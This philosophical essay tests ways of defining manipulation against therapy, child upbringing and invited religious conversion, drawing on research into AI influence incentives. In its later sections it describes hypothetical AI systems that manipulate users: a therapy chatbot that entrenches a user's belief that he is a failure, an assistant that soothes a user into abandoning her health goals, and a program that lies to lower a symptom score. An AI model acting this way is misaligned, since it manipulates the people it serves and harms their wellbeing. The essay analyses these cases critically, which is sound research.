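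*Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans* had no control group, so it compared a rate of 57% among veterans who completed treatment with the 23% and 32% from the research on untreated depression. Therapy may well explain much of the gap. But the veterans had started with high symptom scores, and extreme scores tend to move towards the average when people are retested. Veterans who finished treatment may also have differed from those who dropped out. The result would look much less impressive next to the twelve-month figure of 53%.

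The path-specific objective requires knowing how a client would fare if therapy did everything except change his beliefs. This is even harder to observe, because no trial can include such a client. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify these effects without further assumptions, although a simulation can. They add that psychological states such as beliefs may themselves be hard to observe.

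### Changes that clients did not ask for

Therapy also changes people in ways unrelated to the complaint that brought them in. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) gathered 207 studies that measured personality during treatment or other interventions. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits shifted by about 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The shifts were similar in experiments and in studies that only measured people before and after, so the passage of time is unlikely to explain them all. The type of therapy made little difference. People with anxiety disorders changed the most, and people in treatment for substance use changed the least.

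The main personality change was a fall in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low, followed by a rise in extraversion. Most of the change came in the first few weeks, according to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, which describes such changes as side effects of treating mental health problems.

Randomised evidence points the same way for neuroticism. *Personality Change following Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Severe Health Anxiety* compared 40 people who received twelve weeks of online therapy with 41 who received only basic attention. Neuroticism-related traits fell further in the therapy group, and the change lasted at least six months, while extraversion and aggression hardly changed. All six relevant studies in *Personality changes related to presence and treatment of substance use (disorders)* also linked treatment to lower neuroticism-related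 traits, in one case up to fifteen months afterwards.

But change is not always large. Hengartner, von Wyl and colleagues (2020), in *Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months*, followed 47 outpatients in Zurich. On average, agreeableness and conscientiousness stayed almost the same, and the other three traits they measured changed only modestly.

A personality trait is part of a person's cognitive state θ, though it is not a value. A man who came to therapy about panic attacks may find six months later that he looks forward to parties. A counterfactual baseline would flag this change because he did not request it and would not have undergone it alone, but few people would call it manipulation.

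### Clients who adopt their therapist's values

Changes in values are more worrying. In 1955 Rosenthal observed that clients' values moved closer to their therapists' during successful therapy. Bascuñán, Martínez and Jiménez-Molina (2023), who review the later research, note that this "values conversion" need not involve conscious intention. *Therapists' personal sexual values and their values for clients* cites further studies, including Kelly and Strupp (1992), as evidence that therapists' values often change their clients' values.

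The evidence on whether shared values help people recover is mixed. Bascuñán and colleagues cite Kelly and Strupp as finding that similar values may predict a good outcome, and *Values in Psychotherapy* reports that outcomes are better when values are similar but not identical. Hogan and colleagues found in 2016 that actual differences in values were not significantly associated with outcomes. Lupini, in *Counselor-Client Value Similarity and Dissimilarity, the Working Alliance*, concluded that values affect the working relationship but not the outcome. Dissimilarity accounted for only 4% of the variation in outcomes, and similarity for 1%.

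*Client and Therapist Values in Relation to Drop-Out* studied 78 client-therapist pairs and found that dissimilar values at the start were related to early drop-out. This complicates the evidence on convergence, because the clients least likely to adopt a therapist's values may leave before anyone measures them again. Recovery itself could also bring clients' values closer to their therapists', if people who are no longer depressed tend to value similar things. Only a comparison with people who recovered untreated could separate this effect from the therapist's influence.

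The dispute over outcomes matters for the path-specific objective. If shared values speed up recovery or keep clients from leaving, a program rewarded for either has an instrumental control incentive over those values, and the objective can remove that incentive. If shared values don't affect the reward, any convergence is a side effect, which the objective does not prevent.

Suppose a woman becomes depressed while caring for her elderly parents. Her therapist believes adults should put their own plans first. The therapist never says so, but she leans forward when the client mentions a job abroad and changes the subject when duty comes up. Six months later, every symptom has improved. The client now sees her old sense of duty as a weakness and believes she worked this out by herself.

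A test that checks only for harm would pass this therapy if the client is better off overall than she would have been without it. If the therapist had steered her on purpose, the test would clearly miss the manipulation. The path-specific objective would also allow the change in her sense of duty if that sense had no bearing on her symptoms. A plain comparison with her untreated self would detect the change in values, but it would also flag her recovery.

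Clients are often poorly placed to notice such an influence. Bascuñán and colleagues interviewed 15 expert therapists and 13 former clients in Chile, and all but one of those who regarded therapy as a value-free science were clients. Although 68% of 120 clients in an earlier Chilean survey thought that a therapist's values affect the therapy, knowing this in general is easier than noticing it in one's own sessions.

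A full-information baseline does better here. If the woman had known her therapist's opinions about family duty, she might have discounted the signs of approval or chosen someone else. But it is still difficult to decide which facts are relevant, and a therapist who announced all her opinions might influence her clients even more.

### When treatment makes a client feel worse

Carroll and colleagues (2023) take their counterfactual definition of harm from Richens and colleagues, who count an action as harmful "overall" if and only if the person would have been better off "on balance" without it. Those qualifications matter in therapy because some treatments hurt patients before helping them.

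Suppose a woman has been afraid of driving since a crash. Without treatment, she would rate her distress at 6 out of 10 every week. Her therapist gets her to drive again in small steps, which raises her distress to 8 for the first five weeks. It then drops to 3 and stays there. After five weeks her total distress is 40, compared with 30 without treatment, so the therapy appears to have harmed her. By the end of the ninth week her total is lower than it would have been without treatment, and after twenty weeks it is 85 instead of 120.

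The definition gives the right answer if we wait long enough. But if she gives up after six weeks and her distress returns to 6, then by this definition the therapy has harmed her, even though the therapist did nothing wrong. That may be a fair use of the word "harm", but it doesn't make the therapist manipulative.

Waiting is also a poor safeguard for clients whose therapists are hurting them for no good reason. *Negative experiences in psychotherapy from clients' perspective* (2023) collected 936 statements about clients' bad experiences from 51 studies. In the fifth week, a supervisor who sees only distress scores cannot tell a frightened driver who is making progress from a client whose therapist bullies her. To tell them apart, the supervisor would have to ask what the therapist is doing and why.

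The sums also work only if distress is all that matters. If the driver becomes less anxious and then leaves her husband, we can't say whether she is better off without deciding how much the end of the marriage counts for or against her being so.

### Declaring some beliefs open to influence

A defender of the path-specific objective can answer the false alarm over therapy by noting that designers need not treat every belief as delicate. They could leave hopelessness and self-contempt open to influence while protecting religious and political beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues draw a similar line in their recommender simulation, which treats users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, on the assumption that a system may earn loyalty through good service. They also mention deliberately limited roles, such as a judge who applies the law and ignores the political consequences.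 A counselling program could likewise be limited to treating depression without trying to influence patients' faith.

This works in the numerical example. Once the client's beliefs about himself are open to influence, therapy scores 7 again, and the program still gains nothing by changing his religion. The value judgement is also modest. Nearly everyone agrees that feeling worthless is bad for a person, and the client has usually come to therapy because he wants the feeling to stop.

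The division is harder to apply when a belief fits both categories. Suppose a devout woman believes that God has rejected her because she divorced. If the designers classify this as a religious belief, the program has no incentive to treat it, even though it may be central to her depression. If they classify it as a symptom, the program can score well by weakening her faith.

Therapists also disagree about where the line should go. Some of those interviewed by Bascuñán and colleagues thought they should pass on professional values supported by evidence and keep their personal values out, which is close to the designers' proposal. Others thought no one could separate the two. Some of these concluded that they should hold back, while others saw their own values as a useful part of treatment. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy also holds that therapists' personal values always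 have some influence. *Clinician and client political values in culturally-competent psychotherapy* reports that clients often raise subjects such as abortion, sexuality and parenting, and that a therapist's political values can affect even the diagnosis. The therapist's values may therefore influence what counts as a symptom.

This method also gives no protection to a belief that designers declare open. Suppose a program could lower the client's symptom score by 8 points by telling him, falsely, that his estranged daughter had phoned to ask after him. If the lie cost less than a course of therapy, the method would rate it higher. The designers could add a rule against lying, but then that rule, rather than the method, would separate treatment from manipulation.

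Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is ethically complicated. This is less demanding for designers than ranking every possible belief, but they still have to judge which changes in a person are good.

In a text published by The Focusing Institute, the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin considers a student who decides during therapy to leave school. For Gendlin, whether the decision is good depends on whether the student has become better able to understand his feelings and choose freely, or is running away from difficulties he has not examined. The therapist's own view of higher education does not settle the question. If two students left for these different reasons, and both would have stayed in school without therapy, a counterfactual baseline would treat their decisions alike.

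## Moral upbringing when there are no prior preferences

A client starts therapy with opinions, habits and loyalties that we can compare with her later ones, but a two-year-old who snatches toys has no earlier view about fairness to use as a baseline. Her parents hand the toy back to its owner, point out that he is crying, praise her when she shares, and do the same the next day. By the time she is eight, she thinks snatching is wrong and feels ashamed when she does it. Few influences change a person's values so deeply, and her parents never asked whether she wanted to become that sort of person.

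The argument that baselines fail here has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A baseline needs either a settled standpoint from which to measure a change, or a course of development free of influence.
2. A young child has no settled values, and so no settled standpoint.
3. No upbringing leaves a child uninfluenced, because withholding care also shapes her.
4. Baselines therefore give no verdict on moral upbringing, or a verdict that depends on an arbitrary choice.

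All three kinds of baseline seem to need what the argument assumes they need. A natural-shift baseline requires an undisturbed course of development, and an endorsement baseline requires the child's own verdict. A counterfactual baseline could remove one afternoon's scolding, but that would change almost nothing. It could instead supply the facts the child lacks, but a toddler who fully understood property, fairness and other people's feelings would be a different child, and her parents would have little left to teach her.

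### What infants bring with them

The claim that young children have no settled values needs some qualification, because babies differ in temperament from the start. NIH's *Infant temperament predicts personality more than 20 years later* describes research in which behavioural inhibition in infancy, roughly a wariness of anything unfamiliar, predicted a reserved and introverted personality at 26.

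Some moral responses may also appear early. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants who watched a character struggle up a hill preferred a character who helped it over one who pushed it back. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories and analysed the choices of 567 infants aged between five and eleven months. Only 49.34% of those who saw the social version chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

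Other methods have given more positive results. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants online puppet shows in which one puppet returned a lost ball and another took it away. The infants looked more at the helper. They note that pooled estimates still show a preference for helpful characters when the failed replications are included. But the infants' preference became unreliable when a puppet acted out of character in one scene out of five, as real parents and siblings sometimes do. Geraci (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, found that even five-day-old babies looked longer at helping than at hindering.

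An infant can look longer at a helpful puppet without holding a value. Even an infant who truly likes helpers has no opinion on whether to tell the truth when lying would be easier, or whether to forgive her brother. The premise that young children have no prior preferences is therefore too broad, but a narrower version holds. They have temperaments, wants and perhaps a liking for kindness, but no settled view on most of what a moral upbringing teaches.

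Young children's wants could still serve as a baseline, but a poor one. A two-year-old wants the toy, so a definition that used that want as its baseline would wrongly count every successful lesson in sharing as manipulation. Temperament is no better. Parents who coax a shy girl into talking to strangers work against her temperament, and parents who let her hide behind their legs may strengthen it, but her shyness doesn't tell us whether the parents in either case have manipulated her.

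### What doing nothing means for a child

The inaction policy, followed literally, would kill an infant within days. In practice someone else takes over, and "doing nothing" means whatever that person or institution does. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, shows how much it matters who takes over. It is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care.

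The researchers screened 187 young children living in six Romanian institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They drew slips of paper from a hat to assign half of the remaining 136 to foster care and half to care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had hardly any foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited and trained 56 families. The children were about 22 months old on average, and the study followed them until they were 16 to 18.

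*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines 7,088 observations from 130 of these children. Those assigned to foster care scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on IQ and 0.28 higher on physical growth. Their symptoms of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child doesn't seek or respond to comfort from carers, were 0.61 standard deviations lower, and their anxiety and low mood were 0.22 lower. The trial found no significant effect on attention deficit symptoms, on aggressive and disruptive behaviour, or on the one measure of brain activity.

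These effects stayed about the same size as the children grew up, although the two groups' lives became more alike. By 18, all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had moved into families, and more than half of the foster children had left their original foster home. The comparison therefore probably understates the difference between growing up in a family and growing up in an institution.

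Of the traits the trial measured, callous and unemotional ones, such as a lack of guilt or of concern for others, come closest to values, which IQ and attachment are not. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that twelve-year-olds in the usual-care group were 7.2 times as likely as those in the foster group to score above the cut-off. The groups' average scores did not differ significantly, and in a sample this small the ratio depends on few children. Among boys, how carers had responded to their distress at age three and a half partly explained the effect, but carers' warmth did not.

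The trial supports the premise that withholding care also shapes a child, and it shows why the choice of baseline is arbitrary. The same large difference counts as the foster parents' effect on the children if the institution is the baseline, and as the institution's effect, in the opposite direction, if family life is the baseline. Nearly everyone prefers the second description, but only because they already think a baby should have someone to hold her. The institution was not an influence-free baseline either, because it had its own routines and staff, and too many children for each adult.

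### A year with a mentor

Foster care replaces a child's whole environment, whereas moral upbringing usually works through small additions to it. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, tested one such addition, a German programme called Balu und Du, which gives a primary-school child a volunteer mentor for up to a year. The mentors, mostly university students, spend an afternoon a week with the child, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking.

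The researchers recruited 590 families in Bonn and Cologne who had low incomes, little education or a single parent, and randomly offered 212 of them a mentor. The children were nearly eight on average. The researchers measured how prosocial the children were by combining how many tokens, exchangeable for toys, they gave to a child they didn't know, how much they said other people can be trusted, and how considerate their mothers thought they were. The interviewers did not know who had been offered a mentor, and the mentors did not know what the researchers would measure.

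After the programme, the children offered a mentor scored 27.3% of a standard deviation higher than the control group. Two years later the difference was still 21.7%. A quarter of the children offered a mentor never got one, and among those who did, the estimated effect was 39.8% of a standard deviation. The generosity and trust measures improved, but the mothers' ratings did not improve significantly. Kosse and colleagues report the same lasting increase in their 2020 published version, while CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department review of such programmes, describes the effect as small.

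The effect was still large for about 92 hours with a mentor. Children in every group became more prosocial as they grew older, by 43.8% of a standard deviation over the two years of follow-up. At that rate, being offered a mentor increased prosociality by about as much as fifteen months of ordinary growing up.

A natural-shift baseline would treat the control group as the undisturbed path and count the whole gain as influence, even though the control children were also learning how to treat people, mostly from their mothers. Children whose mothers scored higher on prosociality scored higher themselves, and the programme had the largest effect where the mother scored low. So the mentors were partly changing what the children would have learned at home. This is easy to accept because the mothers had volunteered for the programme. It would be harder to accept if a school arranged the mentor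 without telling a mother who thought generosity to strangers was foolish.

Kosse and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the effect came from contact with a more prosocial adult and another 20% from more time for activities such as conversation and games. On their account, mentors should also shift a child's other preferences wherever their own differ from those of the child's usual carers. A charming mentor who despised foreigners might therefore shift a child's preferences just as effectively, and a distance of 27.3% would look the same for him.

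### Keeping the child's options open

If the child has no standpoint yet, perhaps we should protect the standpoint she will have. The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed this in 1980 as a right to an open future. He began with what he called rights-in-trust, which are "to be saved for the child until he is an adult" (quoted in *Foundation of Child's Right to Open Future*). A baby cannot yet use her right to choose a religion or a career, but her parents can violate it in advance. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) repeats Feinberg's example that cutting off an infant's legs violates his future right to walk.

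Feinberg saw that choosing a standpoint is difficult because parents who want their daughter to fulfil herself also help to make the self she will fulfil. He answered that even a small child has some natural inclinations, which her parents can strengthen until she can take over shaping herself. This is plausible for a girl who loves music, but honesty and fairness often require a child to go against her inclinations.

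Openness is also hard to measure. Feinberg wanted education to send children into adult life with as many opportunities as possible, but every upbringing closes some. A girl who practises the violin for three hours a day gives up the chance to become a gymnast. Counting the remaining options doesn't help, because a farmer's life in a close religious community can't be treated as just one more option for a city child, so someone has to judge which options matter. Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that the idea of such a right adds nothing, since the justified claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, less disputed rights.

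### Habits before reasons

R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, thought some moulding was unavoidable and tried to explain how it could be compatible with reason. In *Reason and Habit: The Paradox of Moral Education* (1963), he observed that we want children to become adults who think for themselves, but that in their most formative years they cannot yet follow the reasoning that would teach them to do so. In his words, they must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Kanwal and Tran trace the same idea to Aristotle, who held that moral education shapes desire through habituation.

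Peters denied that habit must work against thought. A girl who has learned to wait her turn can later ask why people take turns, and can let an injured child go first. But every tradition starts with habits. Parents who raise a bigot also teach habits first and give reasons later, and the reasons sound good to him because the habits came first. So Peters shows that early habituation can be innocent, but we need a further standard to determine when it is.

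Tamar Schapiro, a Kantian philosopher, looks for that standard in the nature of childhood. In *What Is a Child?* (1999), she argues that a child has impulses but no established principle of her own for choosing among them, and so has "no voice which counts as hers". Adults may therefore decide for her in ways that would wrong another adult. But their aim must be to end her dependence, and they may not treat it as a permanent status. Schapiro thinks play is part of how children develop a voice of their own, because a child who pretends to be a doctor and then a pirate is trying out ways of being someone.

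Schapiro's account would explain why the toddler's parents need not ask her permission to teach her to share, but it may underrate children. Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that young children can already care about people and things in a way that makes those attachments their own. A four-year-old who grieves for a dead rabbit does seem to have a standpoint of her own on the rabbit. If so, adults owe some of her concerns more deference than Schapiro's account suggests. One could also judge at least some influences on her from that standpoint, though it would be partial and would cover attachments like this one long before it covered promises or justice.

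Michael Hand puts less weight on the child's state of mind and more on what adults teach. In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), he argues that educators may directly teach moral standards that have a sound justification, and should leave disputed ones open for discussion. He argues that some standards are justified because cooperation is always liable to break down among people who are roughly equal in power, have limited sympathy for one another and want more than is available. Everyone therefore has reason to support rules against killing, stealing and lying, and rules requiring fairness, promise-keeping and help for people in need. Adults may use praise, punishment and example to instil these rules, as long as they also help children to see the reasons for them.

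Hand's account gives the right answer about the toddler and implies that the charming mentor acts wrongly. Critics can object that his argument proves less than he needs, because a person may have good reason to want everyone else to keep the rules without having equally good reason to keep them herself, particularly if she is powerful or good at hiding violations. His list also omits much of moral upbringing, such as modesty, loyalty to family, and how to treat animals. In any case, applying his test requires judging directly whether a standard is justified, and designers had hoped a baseline would let them avoid such judgements about values.

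### Approval from the adult the child becomes

Parents often tell a protesting child that she will thank them one day. This makes later approval the baseline, but the upbringing produces the person who approves. Suppose a girl could grow up in a devout home, A, or a secular one, B. In the notation of the formal models, A produces an adult with the reward function R_A, and B produces one with R_B. The adult with R_A is grateful for her faith and scores A above B, while the adult with R_B is relieved to have grown up without it and scores B above A, so whether an upbringing meets the baseline depends on which adult judges it.

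The test also favours parents who suppress criticism. Suppose 95% of adults whose parents punished every doubt approve of their upbringing, compared with 70% of adults whose parents encouraged them to argue. More people in the second group learned to criticise, and some of them now criticise how their parents raised them. Because the test relies on approval, it would rank the parents who punished doubt higher.

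Disapproval of one's upbringing is better evidence about it than approval. If a woman condemns her upbringing even though the people who raised her tried to make her content with it, we have some reason to listen to her. But later friends or a new religion may have led her to condemn it, and people whose upbringing fully succeeded in making them content with it will never condemn it.

In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), Matthew Clayton compares parents with the state, since both exercise power over people who did not choose to be under it. A liberal state should act on principles that its citizens can accept whatever reasonable religion or philosophy they hold. Clayton asks the same of parents, because the adult a child becomes may hold any of those views. His standard therefore does not depend on what that particular adult happens to think. Parents may give a child a sense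 of justice, because no reasonable adult could complain of having one, but they should not enrol her in a religion.

This breaks the circle, since neither R_A nor R_B decides the matter, but it relies on Clayton's idea of a reasonable adult, which a defender of home A may not accept. His conclusion is also very demanding. Most parents share their faith, or their lack of one, simply by living with their children, and a girl raised without religion may one day regret what she missed. Mills (2023), in *The Case for Restricted Perfectionism in Upbringing*, writes that political liberals appear to have to accept either that their principles do not apply to all citizens or that parents lose much of their right to shape their children's values. He tries to avoid both by defending perfectionism in parenting, which means letting parents act on their own view of what makes a life good.

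### Making inherited values one's own

Historical accounts of autonomy hold that whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how she came to have it. These accounts look well suited to explaining manipulation, because two people can have identical values but have acquired them differently. Childhood is the difficult case for these accounts, since every adult's first values came from somebody else.

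In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to that process, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception and free of influences that disable it. Taken literally, these conditions imply that most moral upbringing does not produce autonomous desires. For example, a toddler who screams when her father returns a toy she took is resisting the development of a value.

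In his later work, Christman proposes a different test: whether the adult would feel alienated from the value if she considered how she acquired it. This test is more plausible, and someone whose parents made her too frightened to think would fail its conditions on reflection. But it again relies on the adult's own standards of reflection, which came from her upbringing. A woman whose parents taught her that obedience is a daughter's highest virtue can reflect calmly on this history and find nothing wrong with it.

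Alfred Mele's account, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), considers how a person acquired her values rather than relying on the adult's opinion. In his best-known example, Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher, and her colleague Beth is equally gifted but has other interests. The dean hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight. The process bypasses Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life, and she cannot realistically shed the new values. For Mele, they are therefore not autonomous, although Ann's identical values may be.

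Unlike Beth, a newborn has almost no capacities to bypass. On a simple reading, then, nobody can wrong a baby in this way, and parents who instil lifelong terror in an infant pass the test as easily as parents who instil trust. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers respond that the values a child receives are authentic if they do not prevent her from growing into someone who can be morally responsible for what she does. This condition rules out instilling lifelong terror, and applying it does not require finding a self that existed before the upbringing. But many very different upbringings produce responsible adults, so the account sets only a minimum standard and leaves most disputes between parents unresolved.

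### Amish parents and compulsory schooling

The US Supreme Court settled such a dispute in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish and Amish Mennonite fathers took their children out after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15, because they believed high school would draw the children away from their faith and community. A local court fined each father five dollars, but the Supreme Court decided in the parents' favour on grounds of religious freedom. It noted that the Amish gave teenagers their own practical training and that only a year or two of school was at stake.

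Each side could have used a natural-shift baseline against the other. If we remove the parents' influence, the teenager goes to high school with everyone else, and the Amish upbringing looks like a large departure from that baseline. If we remove the school's influence instead, the teenager stays on an Amish farm, and the school causes the departure. The formula gives no reason to remove one influence rather than the other.

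Asking the children does little to show whether their upbringing manipulated them. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the Court should have asked them, because a child "harnessed to the Amish way of life" might lose the chance to live any other. One of the three, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of high school, and Douglas accepted the result in her father's case for that reason. Her testimony deserved respect, and most countries have since ratified a UN convention that gives children a right to be heard, although the United States, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes, has not. But her testimony was weak evidence about whether she had been manipulated, because a fifteen-year-old whose parents had completely succeeded in shaping her beliefs would have said the same thing.

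Amish practice includes a kind of consent, since the church baptises only people old enough to choose it. The choice is real, and some refuse. But someone who left school at 14 and whose family and friends all belong to the church has much more to lose by refusing than by joining.

The philosophical accounts disagree about the case. Feinberg's open-future argument favours two more years of school, though a high school that made Amish life unthinkable to a teenager would close off an option too. Clayton would object to parents enrolling their children in the religion, which happens long before the eighth grade. Hand would accept teaching Amish children to be honest and helpful, but would want them to discuss the theology as an open question. Haji and Cuypers could accept either upbringing, since both produce responsible adults. The accounts differ on what children are owed, and knowing more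 about how the three teenagers would otherwise have turned out would not settle that.

### A range of acceptable upbringings

The most promising repair gives up the premise with which the argument began. A baseline may not need a settled standpoint or an uninfluenced child. It could compare a child with other children whose parents also influenced them, provided that they did so acceptably. Let U be a set of acceptable upbringings, θ_u the cognitive state that an upbringing u in that set would produce in this child, and θ_c her actual state. Her distance from the range is

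D = min over u in U of d(θ_c, θ_u)

where d is a measure of distance. In words, we look for the acceptable upbringing that would have brought her closest to how she is now, and measure the gap that remains.

Suppose acceptable upbringings would leave a ten-year-old somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7 on a scale of generosity. A mentored child at 0.6 is at distance zero from this range, even if she would have been at 0.4 without the mentor. A neglected child at 0.15 is at distance 0.25, as is a child at 0.95 whose sect has taught her to hand over everything she owns. Acceptable upbringings can include both religious and secular ones, so no single way of life has to count as natural.

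The range needs to cover methods as well as results. A father who beats his daughter whenever she keeps a sweet for herself may also raise her generosity to 0.6. Unless the comparison includes the way she is generous and how he made her so, his treatment of her won't count as manipulation. Adding his methods to the description solves this, but requires deciding which methods are acceptable.

If designers filled the set with whatever most parents do, then in a country where most parents teach daughters to defer to their brothers, the set would include that lesson and the family that refused to teach it would be flagged. Including every upbringing found anywhere would include the Bucharest institutions. The law is a better guide, since child protection statutes already separate permissible upbringings from neglect and abuse, and legislators have argued about them in public. But those statutes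 record a society's moral judgements, and they mark the point at which the state may step in, so they permit a good deal of manipulative parenting.

Almost everyone would exclude the institutions from the set and include the mentors. A childhood on an Amish farm without high school is a much harder case, and nobody can calculate Frieda Yoder's distance from the range without first deciding whether the range includes such a childhood.

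## Endorsement baselines tested on invited conversion

Hannah, a 34-year-old pharmacist, asks a rabbi to prepare her for conversion to Judaism. She does not yet believe in God and wants him to help her believe. Unlike a toddler, she has settled values, and she chose both the teacher and the change. If we can use a person's own verdict to tell welcome influence from manipulation, we should be able to do so in her case.

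The endorsement baseline has three versions because her verdict could come at different times. Prior consent is her agreement before the lessons begin, later approval is her judgement after they have changed her, and idealised approval is the judgement she would reach if she knew more and reasoned better. Each version matches one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared in their 2024 paper.

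### Whose scores count

Each of these objectives adds up a person's scores for everything that happens over H steps. At step t the world is in state s_t, the system takes action a_t, and the world moves to state s_t+1. The formulas differ only in the reward function that does the scoring:

Initial reward (prior consent): maximise E[ Σ_t R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) ]

Final reward (later approval): maximise E[ Σ_t R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) ]

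Privileged reward (idealised approval): maximise E[ Σ_t R_θ∗(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) ]

Here θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, θ_H is their state at the end, and θ∗ is a state the designer has singled out as the right one to judge by. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which Carroll and colleagues class as a privileged reward. We can use these objectives as baselines by saying that an influence passes if the person, judging from whichever state is used, scores it at least as high as doing nothing.

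The match with consent is imperfect. Hannah agrees to a change in herself, but these reward functions score actions and states of the world, and cannot directly score a move from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can express a wish for influence only indirectly, by giving high scores to the actions that bring it about. If R_θ₀ scores lessons with the rabbi highly, the formula records that Hannah wants lessons, but not how she hopes they will change her.

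### Charlie and the therapy chatbot

Carroll and colleagues illustrate a problem with the initial reward by imagining a user, Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot. The developers learn a reward model from Charlie's current preferences, then train the chatbot in simulated conversations to maximize its score on that model. If Charlie endorses unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot will probably learn to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later.

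Suppose Charlie thinks he is a failure, and in each of ten sessions the chatbot can either agree with him or challenge the thought. Charlie as he is now scores each session of agreement 1 and each session of challenge −1. Ten sessions of challenge would lead to his recovery, and a recovered Charlie would reverse the scores. Doing nothing scores 0.

| Whose scores count | Ten sessions of agreement | Ten sessions of challenge |
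|---|---|---|
| Charlie at the start | 10 | −10 |
| Charlie at the end | 10 | 10 |
| A recovered Charlie, chosen by the designer | −10 | 10 |

By Charlie's initial scores, successful therapy is worse than doing nothing, while a chatbot that feeds his self-contempt passes the test. The damage can also last because of what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Charlie had a good month and began to doubt that he was a failure, a chatbot with this objective would score better by restoring the old belief. Asking Charlie for his preferences again every few months may not help, because he will give the same answers if the chatbot has kept him in that state.

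Charlie's final scores for the two courses are equal, because each course turns him into someone who likes it. In practice a system would favour whichever final self was easiest to please. The same paper describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with fast food, which might well have horrified her when she made the request.

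Only the recovered Charlie's scores give the right answer, and they do so because the designer chose him as the judge. Few people would dispute that choice for depression, but it would be much harder to agree on the right judge for a change of religion.

A defender of prior consent can object that Charlie came to therapy to get better, so the developers should have consulted that wish and ignored his opinion of himself. This is a good objection, and it makes invited conversion a fairer test, because Hannah's request and the rabbi's teaching have the same aim.

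### A convert and a recruit

Hannah's rabbi tells her to attend services for six months before she decides anything. He lends her books, some by people who left the faith, and argues with her about them. She keeps her job, her flat and her sceptical friends. Two years later she believes in God, keeps the Sabbath and is grateful to the rabbi.

Adam, also 34, makes the same request to the leader of a small religious community. He moves into its house, where he sleeps four hours a night and the leader reads his letters. Whenever he voices a doubt, the others treat it as an illness and stop speaking to him until it passes. Two years later he believes too, and he is just as grateful.

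Hannah and Adam both asked for the change and are glad of it, so tests of prior consent and later approval clear both the rabbi and the leader, which is clearly a mistake in the leader's case. A designer might discount Adam's gratitude because the community taught him the standards by which he now judges it. But the same rule would wrongly flag Hannah's conversion as manipulation, because she also judges by standards she learned from her teacher, as a grown child does when she approves of her upbringing.

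Idealised approval does better if we supply only facts about the method. If Adam had known about the sleep, the letters and the silences, he would probably have gone elsewhere, while Hannah would hardly have objected to a reading list. We can then separate the two cases without judging either religion. This works less well for people who would knowingly accept harsh treatment. A novice may enter a monastery knowing that a bell will wake him at three every morning and that he will rarely write home, and most people would respect his decision. But a man desperate after a bereavement might accept Adam's treatment just as knowingly, and the leader who punished his doubts would then not count as manipulative.

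Supplying every relevant fact causes a different problem, because a fully informed Hannah would know whether God exists. If God exists, she would probably approve of the rabbi's lessons. If not, she might think she had wasted two years, however kindly the rabbi taught her. Whether the rabbi counts as manipulative would then depend on whether his religion is true, which a designer would very much want to keep out of a test for manipulation.

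These difficulties also arise in education and therapy. An adult who takes an evening class in economics will usually consent beforehand and approve afterwards, but so may a student whose lecturer marks down every dissenting essay until the dissent stops. A woman who enters therapy for depression has agreed to treatment that should make her feel better. If she also loses her sense of duty to her parents, her gratitude afterwards doesn't show that she would have agreed to that loss.

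### Agreeing to a life one has not lived

Hannah's consent may be weaker than it looks, because she has never been a believer. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change their core preferences. Her main example is having a first child. Helen De Cruz and Rebecca Chan argue that religious conversion is another such experience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*.

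Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out Paul's argument. A rational chooser estimates the value of each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Part of an outcome's value lies in what it is like to live it, which a person assesses by imagining herself there. On Paul's view, she cannot do this for a kind of experience she has never had, so she cannot estimate the outcome's value and the calculation fails.

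Hannah can learn that keeping the Sabbath means a day without her phone, but if Paul is right, she cannot know what that day is like for someone who believes God commanded it, however honest the rabbi is with her. More facts may not be enough even for an idealised Hannah. Villiger quotes the philosopher David Sobel's observation that people can be vividly aware of the facts and still be "dead to the import" of them until an experience makes them grasp it.

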